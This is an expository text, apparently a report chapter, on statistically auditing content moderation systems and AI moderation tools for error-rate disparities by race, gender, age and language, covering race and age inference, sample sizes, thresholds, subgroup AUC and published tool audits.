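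Checking every combination of race, gender and age leaves many groups too small to measure precisely. Five racial categories, three of gender and six age bands make 90 combinations. In the numerical example, group B wrote 19,000 harmless posts. A combination with 1% of them has 190, of which the system would remove about eight if its false positive rate were 4%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from roughly 1.2% to 6.8%, which includes group A's rate of 2%. If an auditor tested all 90 combinations at the usual 5% significance level, four or five would also look unfair by chance even if the system treated everyone alike.

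Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises audits that calculate a single figure for each group and compare it with a fixed limit, because they raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. Ferrara proposes using a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones, and calculating the smallest disparity detectable in a group of a given size. With 190 posts from a group, an auditor has an 80% chance of distinguishing the group's false positive rate from 2% only if that rate is about 5.4% or higher. Finding no significant gap in such a group is therefore weak evidence that the system is fair to it. It is better to choose a few combinations of characteristics in advance, for stated reasons, and to collect extra posts from those groups.

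### Ways of finding out an author's race

Platforms usually ask for a date of birth and sometimes for gender, but seldom for race. McCartan, Goldin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that in many fields the law forbids organisations to collect this information, to prevent direct discrimination. Where collecting it is legal, companies may still avoid asking because many users would find the question intrusive.

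Asking people is still the best way to learn how they identify. The main weakness of a voluntary survey is that those who answer may differ from those who don't. Someone who distrusts a platform because it keeps removing their posts may be less likely than others to tell it their race, and the survey would then understate the gap between groups. Answers can also be wrong. *Race, Ethnicity, and Measurement Error* (2024), a review of large US household surveys, warns that measured disparities may be misleading if the accuracy of the answers varies by race.

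When nobody has asked, American analysts often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a surname and an address. For a person with surname *s* living in area *g*, the probability of belonging to racial group *r* is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r′* | *s*) P(*g* | *r′*)

where the sum runs over all racial groups *r′*. P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group *r*, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of group *r* who live in that area. Both come from census data.

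Suppose 45% of people with a certain surname are Black and 55% are white, ignoring other groups. If Black Americans are eight times as likely as white Americans to live in an area, someone there with this surname has an 87% chance of being Black. In an area where white Americans are three times as likely as Black Americans to live, the chance is 21%. An analyst who classifies everyone above 50% as Black would classify the first person as Black and the second as white. The analyst would therefore misclassify every Black person with this surname who lives in areas like the second.

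The formula also assumes that, within each racial group, surname and location are unrelated. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) shows that this is false in the United States and that the error biases estimates for minorities. Its correction adds data from state voter files on which surnames are common in which places. A more basic problem on social media is that many users give no address or real name.

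LinkedIn, where most people use their real names, combines BISG with a small survey in which members reported their own race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a way to measure the fairness of the company's AI systems for US members.

Researchers who have only public posts often infer dialect instead. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the model that Sap, Davidson and their colleagues later used to find racial bias in hate speech data. Blodgett's team started with 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million users sent in 2013. They matched each tweet to a census block group (typically 600 to 3,000 residents) and averaged the racial composition of the block groups each user tweeted from.

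The model then learned four sets of word frequencies, called topics, one each for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian populations. It repeatedly reassigned every word in every tweet to a topic *k*, with a probability proportional to

(*N*<sub>wk</sub> + β/*V*) / (*N*<sub>k</sub> + β) × (*N*<sub>mk</sub> + απ<sub>uk</sub>)

The first factor measures how common the word is in the topic. *N*<sub>wk</sub> is the number of times the model has assigned this word to topic *k*, *N*<sub>k</sub> is the total number of words in the topic, *V* is the size of the vocabulary, and β keeps rare words from getting a probability of zero. The second factor measures how well the topic fits the tweet and its author. *N*<sub>mk</sub> is the number of other words in the tweet that belong to topic *k*, and π<sub>uk</sub> is group *k*'s share of the population where the author tweets. The researchers set α, the weight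 on location, to 10.

An author whose neighbourhood is 10% Black and 80% white therefore starts with a weight of 1 for the African American topic and 8 for the white one. If five other words in the tweet are already assigned to the African American topic and none to the white one, the weights become 6 and 8. A word that is fifty times as common in the African American topic as in the white one is then assigned to the African American topic with odds of 37.5 to 1. A tweet's wording can therefore outweigh its author's neighbourhood, so some of a person's tweets can count as AAE and others not.

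Blodgett and colleagues checked the result against what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as common in the African American topic as elsewhere, and 13 were at least 100 times as common. The exception, "brotha", seemed to have passed into general use. Constructions such as "I be tripping" were about 12 times as common in tweets by users the model aligned with African American language as in tweets by those it aligned with white language. This is good evidence that the model identified AAE as people wrote it on Twitter in 2013. Since then, more of that vocabulary has probably become general youth slang, and dialect was only a rough proxy for race to begin with.

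An auditor can also ask people to judge an author's race, gender or age from a profile photo, a name and some posts. These judgments record how the author appears to others, which helps in testing whether human reviewers who see profiles treat authors differently. They are less useful for auditing a classifier that receives only text. Authors without photos may be left out of the sample, and coders who guess race from someone's writing make the same kinds of mistake as a dialect model.

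### How Meta measured race in the United States

In November 2021 Meta acknowledged that it lacked the data to tell whether people of different races had different experiences on its services. Austin (2021), in *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*, announced that the company would use BISG and a voluntary survey.

Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) describes the survey, which began on Instagram in July 2022. A notice at the top of the feed sent willing users to the polling company YouGov, which asked one question about race or ethnicity. YouGov stored each answer under a random number without knowing which account it came from. Meta could match the numbers to accounts but could not see the answers.

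YouGov then split each answer into pieces that reveal nothing separately but add up to the original. For example, it could split a 1, meaning the person belongs to a certain group, into 417, −902 and 486. Different pieces went to different universities. When Meta wanted to examine a system, it uploaded an encrypted value for each respondent, such as a classifier's output. The universities jointly added up these values for one racial group, mixed in random noise to protect individuals, and returned only the total.

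This is enough to compare false positive rates. Meta could request the number of harmless posts by Black respondents that it had removed, then the total number of harmless posts they had written, and divide the first by the second. People would still have to judge which posts were harmless. Meta named comparing model performance across ethnic groups as one possible use, but its review of the project the following January gave no results by race (Meta, 2023).

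BISG went into regular use in advertising. Under a settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to make the audience that sees a housing ad more like the audience eligible to see it. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) describes a system that estimates the racial composition of both audiences throughout a campaign and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. Guidehouse, which checks Meta's compliance, reports that Meta applies a 50% threshold to the BISG estimates. Meta can therefore measure racial gaps repeatedly and at scale, but its published figures on wrongful removals don't include any measurements of racial gaps.

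### What misclassification does to a measured gap

Suppose an auditor of the platform in the numerical example uses a detector that tags 80% of group B's harmless posts as B (15,200 of 19,000), along with 5% of group A's (3,800 of 76,000). If the platform removes 4% of the B posts and 2% of the A posts, it removes 608 + 76 = 684 of the 19,000 posts tagged B, or 3.6%. The other 76,000 posts include 3,800 that group B wrote, and the platform removes 152 + 1,444 = 1,596 of the 76,000, or 2.1%. The auditor therefore measures a gap of 1.5 percentage points, when the true gap is 2.

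The two kinds of error happen to cancel out, so the number of harmless posts tagged B equals the number group B wrote. Checking only how many posts the detector assigns to each group would not reveal that it had assigned some to the wrong one.

In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between B's share of the posts tagged B and its share of the other posts. Here those shares are 80% and 5%, so the measured gap is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points. An auditor who knows the shares, for instance from a sample of authors who reported their own group, can divide the measured gap by 0.75 to recover the true gap. The correction matters most for small groups. If B wrote only 2% of the harmless posts, the same detector would tag three of A's posts as B for every one of B's it tagged correctly, and the measured gap would be about 0.5 points.

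This calculation assumes that, within each group, the platform removes posts at the same rate whether the detector tagged them correctly or not. This assumption is likely to fail for a dialect model, because the words that lead it to tag a post as AAE may also lead the classifier to score the post as toxic.

Suppose the platform removes 4.75% of the B posts that the detector recognises but only 1% of those it misses, and 8% of the A posts that it mistakes for B's. The true removal rates for the two groups can still be 4% and 2%, but the measured gap grows to 3.75 points, and dividing by 0.75 would raise it to 5. The auditor would have found a real penalty on a way of writing but mistaken its size for the size of the gap between the groups.

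The error can also go the other way. If the detector relies on names, it may miss members of B who use pseudonyms because they write about contentious subjects. If the platform removes 8% of the B posts that the detector misses and 3% of those it recognises, the measured gap falls to 0.5 points.

| | Rate for posts tagged B | Rate for posts tagged A | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tagging | 4% | 2% | 2 |
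| Errors unrelated to removal | 3.6% | 2.1% | 1.5 |
| More removals among posts that look like B's | 5.4% | 1.65% | 3.75 |
| More removals among B posts that the detector misses | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.5 |

The detector's tagging errors are identical in the last three rows, so an auditor cannot judge from its accuracy alone how far to trust the gap. They can judge this with a sample of authors who report their own group, if they also compare removal rates between correctly and incorrectly tagged posts. Without such a sample, it helps to repeat the audit with a method that makes different mistakes, such as inferring group from surnames instead of dialect.

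### When the platform infers age itself

Race matters here mainly because auditors want to measure it, whereas platforms now infer age to decide what users may see or whether they may have an account. If a platform gets a user's age wrong, it may hide lawful content from an adult or show a child content that the rules were meant to block. Errors in age inference are therefore moderation errors, and they can discriminate by race and gender as well as by age.

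The best public evidence concerns software that estimates age from a photo of a face, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests regularly. In the first results of NIST's current evaluation, announced in 2024, error rates were almost always higher for female faces than for male faces. The average error on a set of visa photos had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years.

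NIST's May 2026 update found smaller errors and smaller demographic gaps among the newest age estimation algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. One company's algorithm, for example, reduced its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years. Women no longer always fare worse. The algorithm with the lowest false negative rate for women, 6.0%, had a rate of 12.8% for men. There is still no single best system, because the rankings change with demographics, image resolution and the age threshold, as Singal (2026) reported in September in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*.

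Australia, which has banned social media accounts for children under 16, tested age estimation in its national Age Assurance Technology Trial. The trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025) gives an average error of 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin types, 2.60 for the middle types and 3.01 for the darkest. The trial compared each figure with the average of the three and accepted any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, a range based on the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice. The darkest group's ratio was 1.11, so the trial found no significant evidence of systemic disparity by skin tone.

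However, average error is a poor guide to who gets through an age gate. Suppose a platform admits only users whom the software estimates to be 19 or older, and the errors follow a normal distribution centred on the true age. About 6% of 14-year-olds would pass if the average error were 2.55 years, and about 9% if it were 3.01 years. Software can therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule on average error and still let through about 50% more children from one group than from another.

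According to the trial's summary, some systems were less accurate for non-Caucasian users, older adults and female-presenting people near an age limit. The trial had too few First Nations participants to test the systems adequately on them. The Guardian later analysed the trial's data and found lower accuracy for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Sorting people by skin type can hide such a gap, because it can split people of one ethnic background across several groups and mix them with people of many other backgrounds.

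Near the age limit, the software makes many mistakes about everyone. With the limit set at exactly 16, the systems in the Australian trial admitted 73% of 15-year-olds, even after the trial excluded two providers for poor performance. They also rejected 13.9% of 16-year-olds according to the trial's results table, or 8.5% according to its text. KGI's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026), from Georgetown University, concludes that a system relying on facial estimates has to reject anyone who is not clearly older than the limit, and that platforms should offer other ways to prove age. But according to the Australian trial, First Nations people, recent migrants and younger users are less likely to have official identity documents. Some of the people whose faces are under-represented in the training data therefore have the most difficulty correcting a wrong estimate.

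Platforms may not use facial estimation for most accounts. After the Australian law took effect, the testing company KJR Labs opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, and the platforms did not ask for proof of age for any of them. The platforms instead profiled users from data they already held, according to Biometric Update's *Accuracy minimums for age checks could bring big social in line with Australian law*. The NIST and Australian figures do not show how accurate that profiling is or whether it works equally well for every group.

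### The privacy objection

Inferring someone's race, age or gender without asking can harm them even if the purpose is to detect discrimination. A stored estimate can leak, and a company or government can later use it for something else. A wrong estimate also assigns someone an identity they would reject. Data-protection law restricts some inference methods for these reasons.

If nobody measures gaps between groups, though, the people they harm have only their own experience as evidence. Austin made this argument for Meta, saying "We can't address what we can't measure". The privacy objection is also weaker when a platform already estimates the same trait for other purposes, as Meta does with race for ads.

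The objection is strongest against attaching an estimated race to every account, but an audit needs only rates for groups. A sample of volunteers can supply those without the platform learning any individual's answer, as the Instagram survey showed. Outside researchers can also sort public posts by dialect without identifying anyone.

Protecting individuals makes small groups harder to study. If the random noise in a total is typically about 50 posts, it changes group B's false positive rate by about 0.3 percentage points, because B wrote 19,000 harmless posts. For a combination of traits with only 190 harmless posts, the same noise changes the rate by about 26 points, which makes the result useless. An auditor studying such a group has to collect data for longer or recruit members who agree to share their posts directly.

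## Comparing error rates between groups

After choosing the groups, an auditor can compare how often the system makes mistakes in each one. The auditor needs a sample of posts, a reliable judgement of which ones broke the rules, and a record of what the system did with each. For each group, the auditor then calculates the false positive rate and the false negative rate, or miss rate, which is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system left up.

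### Sampling and labelling posts

The sample has to include posts that the system left up. An auditor who looks only at removed posts can calculate precision, the share of removals that were correct, but neither of the error rates. In the numerical example, the platform removes 4,720 posts from group A and 1,560 from group B, with a precision of 68% for A and 51% for B. An auditor may suspect a problem from those figures, but can't tell from them that a harmless post from B is twice as likely to be removed as one from A. A sample of appeals is even worse, because it includes only removals that the authors noticed and thought worth contesting.

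A simple random sample contains few removed posts, so it is more efficient to sample removed and surviving posts separately and then weight the results. Suppose people label 500 of B's 1,560 removed posts and 500 of its 18,440 surviving posts. They would find about 244 harmless posts in the removed sample and 495 in the surviving sample. Weighting each removed post by 3.12 and each surviving post by 36.88 gives the correct false positive rate of about 4%, whereas the unweighted counts give 33%.

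The same sample is nearly useless for measuring misses. Only about five of the 500 surviving posts would break the rules, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 7% to 35%. Labelling more of the high-scoring survivors would turn up more misses, but the auditor still needs some low-scoring ones, because politely worded hate often scores low. To measure under-protection, the auditor also has to sort the rule-breaking posts by the group they attack.

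The people who label the sample shouldn't see the system's decisions, and some of them should know the dialect or community concerned. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, recommend publishing who the labellers were, how they relate to the community and how they resolved disagreements. (All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online.)

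An audit can miss a gap in error rates if the people who label its data share the system's bias. The platform in the example wrongly removes 760 of group B's posts. If the labellers also mistake half of those for abuse, the auditor will count 380 wrongful removals among 18,620 posts labelled harmless, a false positive rate of about 2%, the same as group A's.

Measuring error rates without labels is also risky. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a widely used open toxicity classifier on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, and the classifier flagged more of the AAE tweets at every threshold except the extremes. Ghimire reports these flags as false positives by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but acknowledges that some may not have been. In the numerical example, the same assumption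 would turn false positive rates of 2% and 4% into 5.9% and 7.8%, making the disparity look smaller in relative terms. It could also produce an apparent disparity where none exists. If the system flagged harmless posts at the same rate in both groups but 10% of B's posts broke the rules, the apparent false positive rates would be 5.9% and 9.8%.

### How many posts the comparison needs

The number of harmless posts needed from each group depends on the two false positive rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, that the auditor wants to tell apart. For groups of equal size, the standard formula is

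*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 harmless posts per group. Since 95% of posts in the example are harmless, the auditor would need to label about 1,200 from each group.

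A sample of this size can show that a gap exists but can't measure it precisely. It would contain about 23 wrongful removals from group A and 46 from group B, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Narrowing the interval to half a point on either side of the estimate would take about 8,900 harmless posts per group.

Comparing miss rates takes a larger sample because abuse is rare. To distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 30%, an auditor needs about 290 rule-breaking posts attacking each group. At the example's 5% prevalence, a random sample would need about 5,800 posts to include 290 that break any rule, and more to include 290 that attack each group.

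These calculations assume that every post is independent, but a system that misclassifies one of an author's posts will probably misclassify others. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of posts per author and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same author's posts. With ten posts per author and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises from 1,140 posts to about 2,170. Sampling only one post from each author avoids the problem.

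When many groups are compared, the best and worst error rates will differ by chance even if the system treats everyone alike. In simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, ten groups with identical error rates of 10% and 100 test cases each had an expected gap of 9.2 percentage points between best and worst. With 400 cases each, the expected gap was still 4.6 points. The bootstrap, a common way of calculating uncertainty, repeatedly resamples the data within each group. In simulations with a true gap of 10 points, its intervals contained that gap only 64% to 76% of the time, instead of 95%. Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the outcomes among the groups thousands of times to see how large a gap chance alone produces, and reporting the observed gap next to that figure.

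### Choosing a threshold

Both error rates depend on the score at which the system acts. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 30% of posts scoring 0.3 really do break a rule. Let *s* be a post's score, *a* the harm of removing a harmless post and *b* the harm of leaving up an abusive one. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − *s*)*a*, and leaving it up has an expected cost of *sb*. Removal is the less harmful choice when

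*s* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a platform considers a missed attack four times as harmful as a wrongful removal, it should remove posts that score above 0.2. If it considers a wrongful removal four times as harmful, the threshold should be 0.8. The platform has to judge the relative harm before it can use the formula, and the people harmed by missed attacks are often not the people harmed by wrongful removals.

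Many scores, including Perspective's, aren't calibrated. A platform that uses one of these has to label a sample of its own posts, calculate both error rates for each group at several thresholds, and choose a threshold. It should then measure the error rates at that threshold on a fresh sample, because a threshold usually looks better on the data used to choose it.

The same threshold can produce very different error rates across groups. Sabadin and colleagues tested an open multilingual classifier on harmless sentences that resembled hate speech. These sentences typically scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the default threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 42% of them in French and 58% in Portuguese, although it was poor at telling them from hate speech in both languages.

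### Comparing scores across all thresholds

Developers often want to know whether a model's scores are biased before anyone has chosen a threshold. They usually measure this with AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the model ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

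Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, adapted AUC to groups. They divided comments into those that mention a group and all the others, which they called the background, and calculated three versions:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless comments that mention the group. A low value warns of false positives.
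- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic comments that mention the group. A low value warns of misses.

Invented scores for twelve comments show why subgroup AUC is not enough by itself.

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |
| Mentions the group | 0.40, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |

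Among comments that mention the group, every toxic one scores higher than every harmless one, so subgroup AUC is 1. BNSP AUC is also 1, but the model ranks only six of the nine BPSN pairs correctly, for a BPSN AUC of 0.67. The model separates toxic from harmless comments that mention the group, but it scores them all too high. A threshold of 0.55 would make no mistakes on the background comments but would remove two of the three harmless comments that mention the group. Raising it to 0.77 would keep those two but miss two of the three toxic background comments.

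Perspective's first version had this problem. On template sentences containing the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98 but its BPSN AUC was only 0.43. Jigsaw trained a later version with extra harmless examples, and that version's BPSN AUC was 0.91. Borkan and colleagues then tested both versions on real comments from a new collection of 1.8 million, 450,000 of which people had labelled for the identities they mention. They found more bias on the real comments than on the templates. The retraining had helped with short comments, as Jigsaw intended, but made much less difference across comments of all lengths.

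AUC can't replace error rates, because it averages over many thresholds, including ones no platform would use, while users are affected only by the threshold the platform has set. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective had a respectable AUC of 0.83 on ToxiGen, a set of largely machine-written sentences about minorities that contain few slurs. But at the threshold used in the test, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences while flagging only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

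### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

Researchers define equal treatment in several ways. "Equalised odds" requires every group to have the same false positive and miss rates, "predictive parity" requires the same precision, and "demographic parity" requires the same share of posts removed. When one group's posts break the rules more often than another's, a system that makes mistakes generally can't meet more than one of these definitions.

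Let *p* be the share of a group's posts that break the rules, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate. The system correctly removes a share *p*(1 − *m*) of the group's posts and wrongly removes (1 − *p*)*f*, so

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If two groups have the same *m* and *f* but different *p*, their precision must also differ, unless *f* is zero or the system catches nothing. In the collection that Borkan and colleagues built, labellers judged 8.0% of all comments toxic, compared with 28.4% of comments mentioning gay or lesbian people. The table applies the formula to these shares, assuming a miss rate of 20%.

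| | All comments | Comments mentioning gay or lesbian people |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled toxic | 8.0% | 28.4% |
| Precision, if the false positive rate is 4% for both | 63% | 89% |
| False positive rate, if precision is 80% for both | 1.7% | 7.9% |

If a platform required equal precision, meaning that the same share of removals was correct in both cases, it would remove harmless comments mentioning gay or lesbian people more than four times as often as harmless comments in general. Better classifiers reduce the conflict between equal precision and equal false positive rates but don't eliminate it. With a false positive rate of 0.1% in both cases, precision would be 98.6% for all comments and 99.7% for those mentioning gay or lesbian people.

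For moderation, error rates are usually the better standard because they measure how often the system removes acceptable posts and how often it leaves attacks up. Precision, which Meta publishes, is useful for deciding how far to trust a removal or how many reviewers to hire. Equal removal rates are harder to defend when groups actually break the rules at different rates. They make more sense when the labels are suspect, because a group's high share of "toxic" posts may partly reflect the labellers' prejudice or the data collection method.

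The conflict doesn't arise in the numerical example, where 5% of each group's posts break the rules. Cutting group B's false positive rate to 2% would also raise its precision from 51% to 68%, the same as group A's.

### Audits of commercial moderation tools

Platforms rarely give outsiders the data for this kind of comparison. Researchers have instead tested commercial tools on public collections of text, usually sorted by the group each text mentions. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Facebook, Instagram and X do not make clear which models they use, so the results may not apply to any of them.

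Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. The table shows their results on two collections. Civil Comments contains long comments whose abuse is mostly explicit, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has more stereotypes and indirect insults.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
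|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

All five systems missed more of the hateful texts in SBIC. Perspective did well on Civil Comments, but its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset, and strong results on a developer's own data can be misleading.

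The differences between groups were sometimes extreme. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 sentences about Jewish people in ToxiGen. Half of the 400 are harmless, so it flagged at least 185 harmless sentences. The researchers also looked for the words that contributed most to each mistake. Names of minorities often pushed harmless texts over the threshold, while words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful ones to pass. When the researchers changed only the name of a majority group to "gay" in a sentence, scores rose by 0.24 on average.

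About half of the texts in these collections are hateful, which makes the tools look more reliable than they would be in use. Amazon's error rates on Civil Comments imply that 92% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates, only 39% of its flags would be correct on a platform where 5% of posts break the rules.

The reference labels were imperfect too. Two of the researchers read a sample of the apparent errors, 928 false positives and 1,086 misses. Depending on the service, they thought 2% to 13% of the false positives were hateful and 7% to 12% of the misses were not. They were unsure about another 9% to 18%. Label errors at this rate probably can't explain a false positive rate above 90%, but they could explain a difference of a few points between two groups.

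Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at false positives. They divided the false positive rate for texts about each of nine groups by the rate for all texts, so a ratio above 1 means that a tool wrongly flags texts about that group more often than average. (Group B in the numerical example would have a ratio of 1.67, because the overall rate of 2.4% already includes B's posts.) On about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, OpenAI's moderation service had its highest ratio, 2.19, for texts about non-Christian religions, and Meta's Llama Guard had its highest, 2.33, for texts about white people.

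The high ratio for white people may arise because people who mention race online are often arguing about it. When the researchers read 50 wrongly flagged comments from each tool, 42 of OpenAI's and 26 of Llama Guard's were about politics. Some apparent identity bias may therefore be a reaction to heated but permissible argument, though it would still burden the people who most often discuss their own group.

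An auditor who relied on synthetic tests would have missed the OpenAI tool's bias against non-Christian religions, which was obvious in the study's ordinary comments. On Jigsaw's template sentences, the tool's ratio for non-Christian religions was only 0.1, and it was zero for women, men, white people, non-white people, Christians and disabled people. OpenAI had used similar templates in training. The templates did reveal one problem, a ratio of 3.59 for LGBT people.

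Synthetic sentences are more useful for checking whether tools agree. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, combined 125 group names with 55 hateful phrases and optional calls to action, then added neutral and positive sentences for a total of more than 1.3 million. They ran these through seven systems, including Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. For sentences attacking Asian people, it ranged from 0.63 to nearly 1.

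These scores don't translate directly into removals, because each system has its own scale. OpenAI's service appears to flag a sentence at a score of about 0.40, and Mistral's at about 0.63. The general-purpose models gave both a score and a verdict, and the score at which the verdict changed depended on the group targeted. Mistral Large's verdict changed to "hate speech" at about 0.4 for sentences about Christians and 0.5 for those about Asians. This is good evidence that the choice of tool affects who gets protection, although these models are several generations old.

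The systems' scores differed most for sentences that combined a slur with praise. When the slur targeted Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to nearly 1, and those of OpenAI's service from 0.02 to 0.14. Nobody had labelled the sentences for context, so we can't tell from the study which system was right.

### Functional tests in eleven languages

An average error rate doesn't show which uses of language a system misunderstands, so functional test suites use short cases that each test one ability. HateCheck, the best known, was first published in English in 2021 and now has versions in ten other languages. Its cases include slurs used as insults, the same slurs reclaimed to express solidarity, harmless swearing, and replies that quote hate to condemn it. Sabadin and colleagues recount that, in the original English tests, four systems recognised only about 18% to 40% of the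 reclaimed slurs as harmless but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly.

Sabadin and colleagues used these suites to test five open systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of the safety model Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a moderation model trained in 17 languages. They compared results on harmless sentences that resemble hate and hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swearing. Language is relevant to racial bias because it can be a close proxy for ethnicity. The table gives the results for three of the eleven languages. The Hindi cases are in Latin script, as much informal Hindi online is.

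| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed | Hindi: harmless flagged | Hindi: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% | 57.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
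| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Four of the five systems flag less in Hindi because they process the language less well, and they miss far more of the hate. An auditor who reported only false positives would wrongly conclude that these four systems treat Hindi speakers best. The most extreme case is the word list, which never flags anything in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in a different script from the text it checks.

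The differences between languages were larger for more capable models. Average AUC across nine of the eleven languages rose from 0.65 for the small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers who labelled the same cases were far more accurate, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on hateful and harmless cases) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

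Sabadin and colleagues also conclude that PolyGuard fails Arabic speakers in two ways, because it flags more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language and misses more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. The evidence for the misses is stronger, because in their own shuffling test the rates of flagging harmless sentences varied by 12.3 points across languages, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6.

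The test cases are deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't estimate error rates on ordinary posts. The Qwen3Guard models and PolyGuard are meant to judge requests to chatbots, so they were also tested outside their intended task. The authors argue that systems should detect harmful behaviour instead of harmful words, and their company has an interest in that argument. They did not test any system built on that principle, including their company's, so their results show weaknesses in the existing approach but not that the alternative works better.

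### Gender and age

Findings on gender depend on what researchers measure. Hartmann and colleagues found that tools were generally better at separating hateful from harmless texts when the texts were about women than when they were about other groups. But Proebsting and colleagues found that mentioning women raised the risk of a wrongful flag. After adjusting for other identities and length, mentioning women multiplied the odds by about 1.9 for Claude, 2.0 for OpenAI's service and 2.1 for Llama Guard. For men, the figures were 1.3, 1.6 and 1.4. Both findings can be true because a tool can rank texts about women correctly while scoring all of them too high, like the model in the twelve-comment example.

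Neither study shows how tools treat posts written by women. Golunova (2025) argues in *A Misogynistic Glitch?* that algorithms often restrict women's lawful replies to abuse while failing to stop the abuse. The failures with quoted hate make this plausible, since a woman who repeats an insult to answer it may look like the attacker. Testing it properly would require comparing error rates on harmless posts by women and by men.

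According to Sabadin and colleagues, a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes compared the toxicity scores of tweets by author and found that many prominent American drag queens' accounts scored higher than white nationalists' accounts. Dias Oliva and colleagues attributed this to "mock impoliteness", playful insults that help members of a community cope with hostility. The results show that a score based on rudeness can be a poor measure of the harm people cause. However, they are average scores per account, not false positive rates, so they can't show how many posts a platform would have removed.

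Age has received much less attention. None of the nine groups in Proebsting's audit, the eight in Hartmann's or the identities in Borkan's collection concerned age. Fasching and Lelkes included five age groups among their 125. Hateful sentences about these five scored 0.60 on average, compared with 0.77 for gender and 0.79 for race. This suggests that tools are less sensitive to attacks on people's age. But the racial terms included slurs, which can raise scores by themselves, so the comparison with race isn't entirely fair.

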